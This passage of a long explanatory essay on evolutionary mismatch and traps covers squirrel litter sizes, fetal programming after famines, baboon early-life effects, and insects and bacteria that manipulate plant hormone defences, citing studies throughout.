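A mother can expect as many recruits from a large litter as from a small one, even if each pup in the large litter is less likely to survive. For example, she can expect 0.6 recruits from two pups that each have a 30% chance of surviving the winter, or from four pups that each have a 15% chance. These figures are only illustrative, but the study found the same kind of conflict between mother and pups. In years without a mast, pups from large litters grew more slowly and were less likely to survive their first winter.

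According to *Squirrels that gamble win big when it comes to evolutionary fitness*, the University of Michigan's press release about the study, mothers with large litters in poor years took a short-term loss of fitness. The paper reports the loss in the pups and no clear difference in how many pups the mothers recruited. Whether a response is a mistake can therefore depend on whether fitness is measured in the parent or its young, and natural selection on mothers may favour a response that most of their pups would be better off without.

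Squirrels that survived a harsh start did not seem to gain anything from it. Petrullo and colleagues (2024) studied 885 squirrels that had survived their first winter and found that those with a harsher start died younger if no mast came in their second year. The idea of a predictive adaptive response implies the opposite, that a hard start prepares squirrels to cope with later shortages. Those with a harsher start outlived the others only if a mast came that year, perhaps because only the toughest of them had survived that far.

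### What extra food changed

For 14 years, the researchers gave females on a separate study area as much peanut butter as they could eat. There, pups from large litters in non-mast years survived as well as those from small ones, and the mothers of large litters recruited more young, both that year and over a lifetime. The extra food therefore turned a harmless error into a good decision for the mother. Missing a mast still reduced her success that year but no longer lowered her lifetime total.

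Extra food thus removed much of the trade-off between having many pups and having pups that survive. But in mast years on the fed area, selection favoured smaller litters, even though mothers with small litters reportedly recruited fewer pups in those years. The fed squirrels also lived in a different place and at a higher density, so food may not explain every difference.

Petrullo and colleagues (2024) note that peanut butter did not produce the increase in litter size that precedes a real mast. This suggests that mothers respond to something about the spruce trees themselves, not just to having enough food. To imitate this cue, as the recordings imitated a crowd, researchers would first have to identify it.

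### When a mismatch is not a trap

More than a quarter of litters in ordinary years were too large for the food that followed. These litters were not evidence of a trap, because a trap requires a better alternative. A mother that always had small litters would recruit no more young in ordinary years and far fewer in a mast year. An observer who watched for only one season would see slow-growing pups and many winter deaths and might conclude that the mothers were trapped, so strategies for litter size need to be compared over a lifetime.

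A mother who has a small litter before a mast would have done better with a larger one, but her mistake does not fit the definition of a trap either, because mothers can miss some masts without any change in their environment. The playback experiment comes closer, because people broke the link between rattles and neighbours, but we lack evidence that the mothers or their pups ended up worse off.

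The tendency to have large litters could still become a trap if masts became rarer. If masts occur every five years, having a large litter without any cue is worthwhile as long as it reduces a mother's recruits by less than 0.26 in an ordinary year. If they occur every twenty years, the limit falls to about 0.05. A loss that small would be very hard to detect, even in a study that has followed squirrels for over thirty years.

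## People born around famines

Some researchers think that a human fetus prepares for the food supply of the next several decades, whereas a squirrel mother that has a large litter is preparing for a single autumn. In their view, a fetus that receives little food develops a body suited to scarcity, which is prone to diabetes and heart disease if the child grows up with plenty to eat. Modern abundance would have made food in the womb an unreliable cue to food in later life. People whose mothers went hungry while pregnant, in countries that later grew rich, would then be in an evolutionary trap.

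A simpler explanation is that hunger in the womb damages the body, which then does worse in any environment. In that case there is no trap, because the fetus had no better response available. Both explanations predict the same illnesses in a rich country, so researchers have needed other evidence to tell them apart.

### From thrift to forecasting

In 1992 Nicholas Hales and David Barker proposed the "thrifty phenotype" hypothesis (a phenotype is the body and behaviour that an organism develops). They drew on a study of 468 men, in which those who had weighed less at birth and at the age of one were more likely to have type 2 diabetes or impaired glucose tolerance, in which blood sugar stays too high after a meal. According to *Current Thoughts on Maternal Nutrition and Fetal Programming of the Metabolic Syndrome*, Hales and Barker supposed that an underfed fetus protects its brain at the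 expense of other organs, including the pancreas, which makes insulin, and that the adult therefore copes badly with abundant food. In *The thrifty phenotype hypothesis revisited* (2012), Vaag, Grunnet and colleagues write that other scientists were very sceptical at first, but that many later studies of people and animals confirmed the original observations.

In this version of the hypothesis, the fetus sacrifices part of its pancreas to survive now, whatever happens later. *Developmental plasticity research in evolution and human health* points out that only later versions added prediction. Peter Gluckman and Mark Hanson developed the idea furthest with their predictive adaptive response, which helps only if the early prediction is right. In their account, the nutrients that cross the placenta carry information about the outside world, and the fetus develops to suit the conditions they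 indicate. According to Hayward, Rickard and Lummaa (2013), in *Influence of early-life nutrition on mortality and reproductive success*, the resulting body should respond weakly to insulin, use glucose slowly and store more fat, all of which should help when food is scarce.

*Environmental Quality, Developmental Plasticity and the Thrifty Phenotype* compares this account with its rivals. In Kuzawa's model, the fetus relies on its mother's body as a record of past conditions, which should be a better guide to future conditions than a few months' food supply. The "maternal fitness" model also centres on the mother's body, but emphasises that she may manipulate her offspring's development. Other researchers doubt that the changes are useful at all, and compare them to the fetal malformations that some drugs cause.

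### The Dutch Hunger Winter

The most thoroughly studied case is the western Netherlands, where a Nazi embargo cut off food from November 1944 to May 1945. According to *Early-Life Nutritional Programming of Type 2 Diabetes*, average rations fell below 700 kilocalories a day, compared with a normal 2,000 for women and 2,500 for men. People were generally well fed before and after. Because the famine was short and affected a known area, researchers can tell from a person's date and place of birth which months of the pregnancy fell within it.

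Researchers have followed people born around that time in a single Amsterdam hospital. *Cohort profile* explains that they set up the study to test whether hunger before birth leads to chronic disease. Others have used the army records of 400,000 men aged 18. *The mothers have eaten unripe grapes*, a review of the effects of wartime hunger, reports that some studies compared people who had gone hungry in the womb with a brother or sister who had not. This comparison removes many of the differences between families.

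The effects depended on when in pregnancy the mother went hungry. *Pandemic of Pregnant Obese Women* reports that hunger in the last three months accounted for all of the famine's effect on birth weight. Hunger in the middle or last three months led to higher blood sugar in adulthood two hours after a test dose of glucose. Hunger in the first three months was associated with less healthy blood fats, a higher body mass index and apparently more heart disease, so a baby of normal weight could still have been affected.

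The evidence on deaths is less consistent. *Women exposed to famine in early gestation have increased mortality* followed 989 men and 1,002 women up to the age of 76 and found higher mortality in women whose mothers had gone hungry early in pregnancy. An earlier follow-up to age 64 found that such women died more often from heart disease and cancer. But *New Evidence Against the Fetal Origins of Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, describes a study that linked hunger in the first three months of pregnancy to deaths from other causes. With three stages of pregnancy, two sexes and many diseases to compare, some associations will appear by chance, so the general finding that hunger before birth can harm adult health is more secure than any single result.

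### The siege of Leningrad

German forces besieged Leningrad for 872 days, and the hunger there was longer and more severe. According to *The mothers have eaten unripe grapes*, the ration was 460 kilocalories a day, but people received about 300. Yet a follow-up of 549 people found no effect of the siege on glucose tolerance.

| | Dutch Hunger Winter | Siege of Leningrad |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About six months | 872 days |
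| Daily food per person | Under 700 kcal, and 500–600 at the worst point | About 300 kcal |
| Birth weight | Lower after hunger in late pregnancy | Lower by 500–600 grams |
| Glucose tolerance in adulthood | Worse after hunger in mid or late pregnancy | No difference found |

*Early-Life Nutritional Programming of Type 2 Diabetes* gives the explanation that supporters of forecasting prefer. Food was plentiful in the Netherlands after the famine, so people born around that time faced conditions that didn't match the forecast. In Leningrad, food stayed scarce for much longer, so the forecast was roughly right.

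But the contrast may have other causes. The siege may have killed so many of the weakest babies that the survivors were unusually robust. The study was also small. Even if its 549 people had been split into two equal groups, it would have missed a rise in diabetes from 10% to 15% more than half the time.

Evidence from Ukraine also fits poorly with the mismatch explanation. *Childhood nutritional stress and later-life health outcomes in medieval England* cites a finding that early exposure in the womb to the famine of 1932–33 more than doubled the risk of later disease, which *Overweight and obesity at age 19 after pre-natal famine exposure* identifies as type 2 diabetes. Ukraine did not become rich after its famine, and was under German occupation less than ten years later. If hunger before birth led to diabetes in Ukraine, poverty after the siege can hardly be the whole reason researchers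 found no effect in Leningrad.

*Maternal nutrition and its intergenerational links to non-communicable disease metabolic risk factors* reviewed 11 studies of famines. Five studies of the Dutch famine and two of the Chinese famine of 1958–61 found worse blood pressure, blood fats or glucose metabolism in people whose mothers had gone hungry. The other four found no significant differences, and only one was about Leningrad. Since studies of other famines also failed to find harm, the Leningrad result may not need a special explanation such as the lack of a mismatch.

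### Forecast or damage?

The alternative to the forecasting explanation is called the "developmental constraints" or "silver spoon" hypothesis. It holds that a good start in life is better than a bad one, whatever environment a person later lives in. Lea, Tung and colleagues (2018), in *Developmental plasticity*, explain that evolution may still have shaped how a fetus responds to hunger. Protecting the brain at the expense of the pancreas is better than dying, even if it does harm later. On this account, the benefit is immediate and does not depend on future conditions.

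The table shows what each explanation predicts. The figures are invented, and stand for the average number of surviving children a person has.

| | Food scarce in later life | Food plentiful in later life |
|---|---|---|
| Food scarce in early life | Damage: 2. Forecast: 3 | Damage: 4. Forecast: 4 |
| Food plentiful in early life | Damage: 3. Forecast: 2 | Damage: 5. Forecast: 5 |

Both explanations predict that people with a hungry start will have one fewer child when food is plentiful in later life. The predictions differ only when food is scarce. If early hunger does damage, these people will still have one fewer child, but if the fetus makes a forecast, they will have one more.

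Statisticians call this kind of pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of early conditions depends on later ones. A comparison within a rich society cannot reveal it, however many people it includes, because everyone had plenty to eat as an adult. *Testing the evolutionary basis of the predictive adaptive response hypothesis* (Hayward and Lummaa, 2013) makes this point about the Dutch famine studies. Not every interaction is evidence of forecasting, because one would also appear if early damage mattered less when food was scarce. The best evidence for forecasting would be people with a hungry start doing better than others in hard times, which damage alone would never produce.

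The answer affects how to care for children who went hungry early in development. Doctors might try to keep them in similar conditions if a fetus adjusts its development to the conditions it is likely to face later, but if early hunger does damage, these children need good food even more than other children do.

### Births before the Finnish famine

Hayward, Rickard and Lummaa studied a population in which many people experienced severe hunger later in life. Finland had several poor harvests in the 1860s, and in 1867 the crops failed almost completely. *Mothers facing greater environmental adversity experience increased costs of reproduction* puts the excess deaths at 110,000, or 5% to 10% of the population.

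The researchers used church records from two rural parishes to follow 1,643 males and 1,593 females who were between 1 and 50 years old when the famine struck. They estimated the food available around each person's birth by averaging three years of local rye and barley harvests. The best harvests were four times as large as the worst. If early hunger prepares people for later hunger, those born around bad harvests should have survived the famine best.

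Females born around the best harvests were over 10% more likely to survive the famine than those born around the worst. For males, the difference was over 8% for rye harvests, while barley harvests had no effect. This difference was largest among the poor. Married women born around good barley harvests were also more likely to have a child during the famine, but early harvests made no clear difference for married men.

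For males as a whole, adding rye harvests barely improved the statistical model. The evidence was strong only when the effect was allowed to differ by social class. Among females, only children benefited from good rye harvests. When the researchers analysed adults alone, the group Gluckman and Hanson's hypothesis is mainly about, they found fewer significant effects, partly because the sample was smaller. But even among adults, there was no sign that people born around bad harvests had an advantage.

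Most deaths in the famine were from infections such as typhus and dysentery. Hayward and colleagues argue that the famine is still a fair test of a metabolism built for scarcity, because hunger makes infections more deadly and infection would have accompanied hunger throughout human evolution. They accept that harvests in Finland may have varied too unpredictably for forecasting to be worthwhile there. That is a weak defence of the hypothesis, which describes a response that humans are supposed to share with other mammals, not one specific to Finland.

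Hayward and Lummaa compared good and bad conditions early and later in life, using records from four Finnish parishes between 1751 and 1877. They analysed deaths among 4,251 children and about 2,000 adults, and births to 629 married women. People whose early and later conditions matched did not survive better. Children born around cold springs were the most likely to die when another cold spring came, the opposite of what forecasting predicts. Hayward and Lummaa mention one study with a different result, in which the best season to be born in a historical Canadian population depended on habitat quality, and people who later moved to the other kind of habitat lost the advantage. But that study covered only deaths after age 60, which have less effect on evolution.

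*No increased mortality in later life for cohorts born during famine* compared 161,744 people born during the Finnish famine with people born in the five years before and after. More of the famine-born babies died during the crisis, but the survivors lived as long as the others. This is hard to explain as a wrong forecast, and simple damage would be expected to shorten the survivors' lives. The famine may have killed the frailest babies and so hidden the harm to the rest.

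Evidence from the Gambia suggests that early hunger does damage. *Childhood nutritional stress and later-life health outcomes in medieval England* cites a study of people born there in the twentieth century, which found that those born in the annual hungry season were more likely to die as adults than those born at harvest time, even though hungry seasons would have recurred throughout their lives.

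### Wild baboons

Researchers have studied the baboons of Amboseli in southern Kenya since 1971. Annual rainfall there varies more than fourfold, so a female born in a drought may live through both dry and wet years as an adult. In 2015 Amanda Lea and colleagues analysed 50 females that had experienced both kinds of year as adults. Those born in a drought were less likely to conceive when drought returned, and slower to start cycling again after giving birth. Females therefore did worst when a drought in adulthood matched the one they were born in, as the damage explanation predicts. Lea and colleagues report that studies of roe deer and bighorn sheep also supported the damage explanation over forecasting.

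A newer analysis of the same baboon population does not clearly support either explanation. In *Testing early life effects frameworks*, Rosenbaum, Malani and colleagues (2025) used records of up to 295 females from 1974 to 2023. They related rainfall in a female's first year and her mother's rank when she was born to whether she conceived in a given month, whether a pregnancy led to a live birth, and whether the infant survived to 70 weeks. To test forecasting, they compared each female's outcomes across years that resembled her early life more or less closely, so that permanent differences between females could not affect the result.

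Neither early rainfall nor the difference between early and later rainfall had a detectable effect on any outcome. Females born to low-ranking mothers lost more infants, but the evidence was weak after a correction for the number of tests (*q* = 0.095). Infants also died more often when their mother's rank had changed a great deal since her own birth. The estimated difference between small and large changes in rank was about 44 percentage points, but it was very uncertain and far from significant after the correction (*q* = 0.44).

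Even a clear effect of rank would have been hard to interpret. Females may fall in rank because they are sick or injured, and rise when a group splits under food stress. Either event could harm infants without any mistaken forecast. Daughters also tend to inherit their mother's rank, so an apparent effect of rank at birth may come from rank in adulthood.

The newer study differs from the older one in more than size. The 2015 analysis looked for an interaction between early and later conditions, and Malani, Archie and Rosenbaum (2022), in *Conceptual and analytical approaches for modeling the developmental origins of inequality*, used simulated data to show that this standard test often confuses forecasting with damage. Some algebra helps to explain why. Suppose *e* is the quality of the early environment and *l* that of the later one, and a mismatch reduces fitness by

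(*l* − *e*)² = *l*² − 2*le* + *e*².

The interaction is the product *le*, which comes with two squared terms. Researchers who include the product in a model but omit the squares can therefore attribute an effect to the wrong cause.

Rosenbaum and colleagues instead predicted each outcome from *e*, the size of the mismatch |*l* − *e*|, the squares of both, and their product. If females with better early conditions do better at a given level of mismatch, that supports damage. If females with a larger mismatch do worse for given early conditions, that supports forecasting. In simulations, this method detected damage every time and forecasting 90% of the time. However, for given early conditions, any change in later conditions also changes the mismatch, so no formula can fully separate the effects of later conditions from those of mismatch.

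Early death can also create a false impression of forecasting. Rosenbaum and colleagues give the example of roe deer, in which only the strongest fawns survive a harsh start. Adults born in harsh years may therefore cope well with later hardship simply because the weak ones have already died. Most studies of people have ignored this possibility.

Damage may still affect how many young a baboon raises, because females that go through several kinds of early hardship die much younger. In Amboseli, lifespan explains 80% to 90% of the differences between females in lifetime reproductive success. An analysis of fertility alone would not detect this effect.

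### Do parents prepare their young?

Experiments on plants and short-lived animals avoid many of these problems because researchers can control the conditions that parents and offspring experience. Biologists use the term "anticipatory parental effect" for cases where parents prepare their offspring for the conditions the parents themselves experience. If parents do this, offspring should do best when their conditions match those their parents experienced.

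In 2013 Uller, Nakagawa and English pooled the results of 58 such studies in *Weak evidence for anticipatory parental effects in plants and animals* and found little support for these effects. *Environmental variation mediates the evolution of anticipatory parental effects* adds that the effects were small compared with those of the offspring's own environment.

A later, larger meta-analysis was much more positive. In *Empirical patterns of environmental variation favor adaptive transgenerational plasticity*, Yin and colleagues pooled 1,170 effect sizes and found substantial support for such plasticity. But Sanchez-Tojar, Lagisz and colleagues, in *The jury is still out regarding the generality of adaptive ‘transgenerational’ effects*, identified biases in the meta-analysis's literature search, data and analysis. They also found it hard to distinguish anticipation from "condition transfer",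 in which parents in good condition simply produce offspring in good condition. A meta-analysis that mixes anticipation with condition transfer, which is the silver spoon hypothesis applied to parents, cannot show that parents make forecasts.

The recent study *Evolutionary shifts in condition-transfer effects but not anticipatory maternal effects* separated the two effects in Trinidadian killifish, a small freshwater fish, and reports that only condition transfer had evolved.

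Stamps and Bell (2020) distinguish experiences that only provide information from those that also change the body directly. Famine is a poor cue for testing forecasts because a lack of food weakens an animal whatever it may signal. Predators are a better cue, since their smell can warn an animal of danger without injuring it. *Predator-induced transgenerational plasticity in animals* (MacLeod, Monestier and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of offspring whose parents had been exposed to predators. Lea and colleagues consider experiments with recorded sounds the most convincing evidence for forecasting, and cite work on zebra finches and red squirrels, although later squirrel studies have cast doubt on whether the mothers' response is beneficial only when squirrels are crowded.

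### How stable must the world be?

Forecasting can evolve only if early conditions predict later ones. In 2013, Nettle, Frankenhuis and Rickard modelled a long-lived animal that could speed up its reproduction after a hard start. They found that for forecasting to evolve, early cues would have to be very reliable and conditions would have to stay almost the same from one year to the next.

A long life makes forecasting difficult because the correlation between years weakens as they get further apart. Suppose each year is linked to earlier ones only through its resemblance to the year before, with a correlation of *r*. Two years that are *n* years apart then have a correlation of *r*ⁿ. Women in Hayward and Lummaa's records had their first child at about 26, so the correlation between the year they were born and the year they first gave birth would be about *r*²⁶.

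| Correlation from one year to the next | Correlation between birth and age 26 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.77 |

In Ashander and colleagues' model, a plastic response is harmful when its strength is more than twice the predictability of the environment. With a yearly correlation of 0.90, a fetus should therefore make less than an eighth of the adjustment that a perfect forecast would justify. Real correlations can be much lower. *Empirical patterns of environmental variation favor adaptive transgenerational plasticity* gives a correlation of about 0.2 for temperature from one year to the next, so conditions in the year of birth barely predict those even three years later. Prediction is much easier for an animal that breeds within a few months, which may be why the best examples of forecasting come from voles and other short-lived species.

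Experiments confirm that forecasting can evolve when the future is predictable enough. In one described by Lea and colleagues, researchers switched *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm with a short life cycle, between normal air and air without oxygen every generation. A mother's environment was therefore a perfect cue that her offspring would face the opposite conditions, and mothers evolved to supply their embryos with the energy reserves they would need.

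Some human conditions are also much more stable than the weather. A family may stay poor for generations, and a mother's body reflects many years of food, not just the months of pregnancy. Kuzawa's model relies on such long-term signals, and it is a reasonable reply to the calculation above. Under this model, a brief famine is a poor test, because a few months of hunger may barely affect the signal. Rank in baboons should be a good test, since a female's rank at birth and her rank in adulthood had a correlation of 0.71 in the data on infant survival. Even there, the data showed no significant evidence that a mismatch does harm.

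In *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects*, Frankenhuis, Nettle and Dall (2019) think the debate has stalled because few researchers have measured how reliable early cues are or how long conditions last. They suggest that social conditions may differ from other conditions in these respects.

Another reply is that the fetus or child predicts the future of its own body rather than of the outside world. *Can environmental conditions experienced in early life influence future generations?* calls this an internal predictive adaptive response. If early hardship shortens a girl's life expectancy, she may do better to mature and have children sooner. This works even if harvests are completely unpredictable, because the damage stays with her.

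The internal version is more plausible for humans than the original, but it does not explain diabetes as a mismatch. In this version, early damage is real and the body makes the best of it. Plentiful food in adulthood would not make the cue false, so a person who grew up after a famine would not be in a trap unless better food or medicine had repaired the damage but left the timetable for early reproduction in place. To test this version, researchers need to know whether individuals with a hard start begin to reproduce earlier, and whether those that do leave more offspring than equally damaged individuals that wait. Rosenbaum and colleagues addressed neither question, because their study began with females that were already cycling.

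## Plants misled by insects and bacteria

Some insects and bacteria benefit when a plant responds to a misleading cue that they produce or cause. Biologists call this manipulation. It differs from earlier cases, such as a mayfly mistaking a road for water, in which nothing benefits from the mistake. In manipulation, natural selection can improve a misleading cue that helps the insect or bacterium reproduce.

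### Two defences that suppress each other

Plants switch on many of their defences only when under attack, and two hormones largely determine which ones. Jasmonic acid, or jasmonate, mainly activates defences against chewing insects and against microbes that kill plant tissue and feed on it. Salicylic acid, or salicylate, mainly activates defences against microbes that feed on living tissue.

Raising either salicylate or jasmonate often suppresses the other. *The phytotoxin coronatine is a multifunctional component of the virulence armament* (Geng, Jin and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment on *Arabidopsis*, a small laboratory plant related to cabbage, in which plants that could not accumulate salicylate built up 25 times as much jasmonate as normal plants when bacteria infected them. This antagonism lets a plant direct its defences at the attacker it has. But as *CsCOI1 regulates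 plant growth and defense in citrus* points out, it also exposes the plant to manipulation, because an attacker can trigger one defence to weaken the one that harms it.

### Whiteflies and the neighbouring tomato plant

The whitefly *Bemisia tabaci* is an invasive, sap-sucking crop pest. Tomato plants respond to it much as they would to a microbe. Within days, their salicylate rises and their jasmonate falls, which helps the whiteflies. According to *Plant resistance against whitefly and its engineering*, whiteflies survived better and laid more eggs on mutant tomatoes that lacked jasmonate, and did worse on tomatoes with strengthened jasmonate defences. The insects appear to cause the response, since *Salicylic and jasmonic acid crosstalk manipulation by whiteflies weakens larval parasitoid recruitment* (2026) reports that several whitefly proteins activate the salicylate pathway.

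A plant under attack also releases odours. Neighbouring plants that detect them often become primed, meaning they respond faster or more strongly to a later attack. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne host–plant manipulation by whiteflies via an inducible blend of plant volatiles*, tested whether whiteflies exploit this warning.

Researchers put two tomato plants, each with 150 whiteflies, in a glass chamber and pumped the air into a second chamber that held two healthy plants. A cotton swab in the connecting tube kept the insects out. After 24 hours, they put whiteflies on the second pair of plants. Control plants received air from healthy plants instead.

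The odours alone did not change jasmonate or salicylate levels, but they changed how the plants responded to whiteflies. In control plants, jasmonate, but not salicylate, rose within a day of the attack. In plants exposed to the odours of infested neighbours, salicylate rose instead, and after 24 hours they had about half as much jasmonate as the controls.

Females laid about as many eggs on exposed plants as on control plants, but their young developed faster on the exposed plants. Three weeks after the adults arrived, significantly more of the nymphs on exposed plants had reached the fourth and last nymphal stage. Development was faster only if the neighbours had been infested for five or seven days, not one or three. *Jasmonic Acid-Dependent Defenses Play a Key Role in Defending Tomato* found that these defences act on whitefly nymphs but not on adults, which is consistent with the similar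 egg numbers.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with odours from plants that caterpillars or bacteria had attacked.

| Attacker of the neighbouring plant | Jasmonate in the exposed plant once attacked | Salicylate | Whitefly nymphs | Effect on the original kind of attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiteflies | Lower | Higher | Developed faster | Benefited |
| Caterpillars | Higher | Little change | Developed more slowly | Gained over 40% less weight |
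| Bacteria | Lower | Higher at first | Developed faster | Multiplied less |

So the odours of plants attacked by caterpillars or bacteria prepared neighbours for the right attacker, but whitefly-infested plants prepared them for the wrong one. The three compounds that whitefly-infested plants released in larger amounts were also part of the odour of bacterial infection, but caterpillars did not increase any of them. Two of them, β-myrcene and β-caryophyllene, were enough on their own to shift the neighbours' hormones and make the whitefly nymphs develop faster.

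The hormone results rest on only three samples per treatment, each pooled from two plants. The experiment also measured how fast whiteflies developed, but not how many descendants they left. Whiteflies on the first plant do not obviously benefit from the effect on neighbouring plants unless they or their offspring move there. That effect could be a by-product of the suppression that helps them on the first plant.

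### Is the plant making a mistake?

A response that helps whiteflies does not necessarily harm the plant. Zhang and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that preparing for microbes might benefit tomatoes if it protected them from the viruses that whiteflies carry, but they could not test this because they had used virus-free insects.

*Airborne β-caryophyllene disrupts virus–vector mutualism by priming tomato defenses* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared virus-free whiteflies with whiteflies carrying begomoviruses, which stunt tomatoes and make them drop their flowers. Plants with virus-carrying whiteflies released more β-caryophyllene on the second and third days than plants with virus-free ones. When the researchers exposed other tomatoes to this compound and then to virus-carrying whiteflies, the plants raised their salicylate and lowered their jasmonate. Plants exposed to the compound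 from genetically modified neighbours also had less virus.

The researchers then counted seeds, which are a much better measure of a plant's fitness than its hormones. With virus-carrying whiteflies, exposed plants produced significantly more seeds than unexposed ones. With virus-free whiteflies, exposed plants produced marginally fewer seeds in one experiment and about as many in another. The whiteflies also did better on exposed plants, so insect and plant can both gain from the same response.

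Whether a tomato plant should respond therefore depends on how often whiteflies carry a virus. In tomato fields in Zhejiang, China, more than 70% of whiteflies carried one. If carriers are spread evenly and five whiteflies visit a plant, the chance that none carries a virus is only about 1 in 400. The odour is then a highly reliable cue to a virus, and a plant that prepared for insects instead would usually do worse. Responding to the odour would be a trap only where few whiteflies carry viruses, and even there the seed counts suggest a small loss.

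Plants may also benefit from wasps. *Encarsia formosa*, a wasp whose larvae develop inside young whiteflies, preferred the smell of infested plants that had been exposed to β-caryophyllene. Whether whiteflies gain overall outdoors may depend on how many of these wasps are present.

But it is less clear that natural selection shaped the response to resist viruses. β-caryophyllene primed this defence in five of seven cultivated tomato varieties but only one of four wild species. Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that wild tomatoes need it less because they already resist the viruses better. Perhaps the response also spread in cultivated tomatoes for an unrelated reason, and happens to help in fields full of infected whiteflies.

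Whiteflies can also weaken a plant's defence against other insects. Plants under attack by caterpillars release odours that attract parasitic wasps, a response that depends on jasmonate. *Salicylic and jasmonic acid crosstalk manipulation by whiteflies* reports that adding whiteflies to *Arabidopsis* plants infested with cabbage white butterflies made the plants less attractive to a wasp that attacks the caterpillars, but not to one that attacks the eggs.

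### A bacterium that imitates a hormone

*Pseudomonas syringae* is a bacterium that causes disease in many crops, including bacterial speck in tomatoes. It feeds on living tissue, so plants need the hormone salicylate to defend against it. Some strains make a toxin called coronatine, which imitates the active form of another hormone, jasmonate, and triggers the defence against insects instead. The toxin acts on the plant's own cells, which normally encounter jasmonate only when the plant has made it.

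Geng and colleagues describe how the toxin coronatine helps the bacteria at two stages, the first of which is entry into the leaf. Bacteria on a leaf gather around its stomata, the pores through which the leaf exchanges gases. The plant detects the bacteria and closes the pores, but coronatine reopens them. Mutant bacteria that cannot make coronatine do not reopen the pores.

The second stage takes place inside the leaf. In an undisturbed cell, proteins called JAZ repressors keep jasmonate's target genes switched off. Jasmonate joins these repressors to a receptor protein, COI1, which marks them for destruction. Coronatine fits the same binding site and has the same effect. Once the repressors are gone, the cell switches on genes that reduce the production of salicylate and convert some of what remains into an inactive form. *Type III Effectors of Pseudomonas syringae pv. tomato DC3000* (2026)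 describes the same main steps.

*Investigation of Intercellular Salicylic Acid Accumulation* measured salicylate in the fluid between the cells of *Arabidopsis* leaves 48 hours after infection. The concentration was about 200 nanograms per millilitre in leaves infected with normal bacteria and about 1,400 in leaves infected with the mutant bacteria, which also multiplied less. Geng and colleagues report that the mutants grew well again in plants with defective salicylate signalling, so suppressing this hormone is a large part of what the toxin does.

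Coronatine may be a supernormal stimulus. It binds to the receptor slightly more strongly than the real hormone does, and it may resist the processes that break that hormone down.

### Why plants keep responding

One possible reason is that real warnings outnumber fakes. *Beyond the Halo* (2026) lists only seven varieties of *P. syringae* reported to reopen stomata with coronatine, while chewing insects attack plants almost everywhere. But other microbes exploit the same pathway, and *Evolutionary mechanisms underlying bacterial adaptation to the plant environment* (2026) reports that imitation of plant signals has evolved independently in diverse pathogens. A list of strains also doesn't show how often bacteria cause a rise in jasmonate signalling in wild plants, which is the figure that matters. For whiteflies, the 70% from Zhejiang is at least a direct measurement, though it covers only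 crops in one region.

Another reason is that ignoring jasmonate would do more harm than responding to fakes, and the evidence for this is strong. *Salicylic acid and jasmonic acid in plant immunity* reports that *Arabidopsis* mutants that cannot make jasmonate are much more vulnerable to caterpillars. Plants without a working COI1 receptor resist *P. syringae* better but cannot produce fertile pollen. Insensitivity to jasmonate would therefore help a plant during an infection but leave it far worse off over its lifetime.

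A plant could avoid this dilemma with a receptor that responds to jasmonate but not to coronatine. In *Host target modification as a strategy to counter pathogen hijacking*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2015) tried to make one, first by changing 42 of the receptor's amino acids one at a time. Half of the changes stopped the receptor from working with coronatine, but all of those also disrupted its response to jasmonate.

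Coronatine is more rigid than jasmonate, and researchers used this difference to make a receptor that is less sensitive to coronatine. They replaced an alanine in the binding site with valine, a slightly larger amino acid, which left too little room for coronatine, while jasmonate could bend to fit. The altered receptor needed about 100 times the usual amount of coronatine to respond strongly, but roughly the usual amount of jasmonate. *Arabidopsis* plants with this receptor set a normal number of seeds, remained well defended against insects and resisted two strains of coronatine-producing bacteria.

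This result is relevant to the third explanation, that plants have not had time to adapt. Changing a single letter of DNA can turn alanine into valine, so this mutation must have arisen many times in wild plants. If it were as useful outdoors as it was in the laboratory, it should have spread. Either plants encounter coronatine too rarely for the mutation to be favoured, or the mutation has a drawback that the experiments missed, such as weaker defence against particular insects. Plants may still not have had time to adapt where the bacteria have only recently become common, but a shortage of suitable mutations is not a convincing reason for the delay.

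Plants may already have partial counter-adaptations. Geng and colleagues note that some JAZ repressors bind coronatine poorly, which could be a defence against it. *Systemic acquired resistance signaling molecule N-hydroxypipecolic acid is involved in Age-related resistance* (2026) found that the bacteria activated jasmonate genes in young *Arabidopsis* plants but not in mature, resistant ones. The mature plants may be insensitive to coronatine or may stop the bacteria from making it. Breeders can also add defences. *Design of a bacterial speck resistant tomato by CRISPR/Cas9‐mediated editing of SlJAZ2* describes a tomato with an edited repressor gene.

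### Lures that people set for pests

People manipulate animals in much the same way when they use lures against pests. *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017) argues that pest controllers could use lures better if they thought of them as evolutionary traps. It distinguishes accidental traps, in which nobody sends a signal, from deception, in which a sender gives false information. A trap that people set on purpose can be both an evolutionary trap and a deception.

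The main example is the removal of more than 230,000 feral goats from three islands in the Galápagos. Ground hunting eliminated 84% of the goats, and aerial hunting another 15%. The last few were the hardest to find, and earlier attempts had failed at this point. The hunters therefore put radio collars on captured females and released them, and these females sought out other goats and revealed where they were. Later the team sterilised some of these "Judas goats" and gave them hormone implants that kept them in heat, which lured wary males out of hiding. The goats' attraction to company and mates, which is normally useful, led hunters to them.

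Trap crops work on a similar principle. In Africa, researchers identified the plant odours that attract stem-boring moths, then looked for plants that release many of the same odours but are poor food for the larvae. Farmers who plant these around their maize draw the moths away from it.

Any lure that kills or sterilises the animals it attracts also favours those that ignore it. Robertson and colleagues recommend several ways to slow the evolution of resistance:

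- combine several cues, so that an animal insensitive to one still responds to the others
- alternate cues over time or between places, so that selection does not keep pushing in one direction
- exploit behaviour closely tied to survival or reproduction, which tends to vary less genetically
- save the strongest lure for the stage when it matters most, as the goat hunters did

This advice is sensible but rests mostly on theory. Their examples of animals that evolved to escape traps involve accidental ones, such as the red-legged frogs that took 70 years to evolve avoidance of introduced bullfrogs. The meta-analysis that Faunalytics summarised comes from the same article and also covers accidental traps, so it is not direct evidence of how well lures control pests. It found a link between stronger preference and larger losses, but this is uncertain because the confidence intervals for severe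 and equal-preference traps overlapped.

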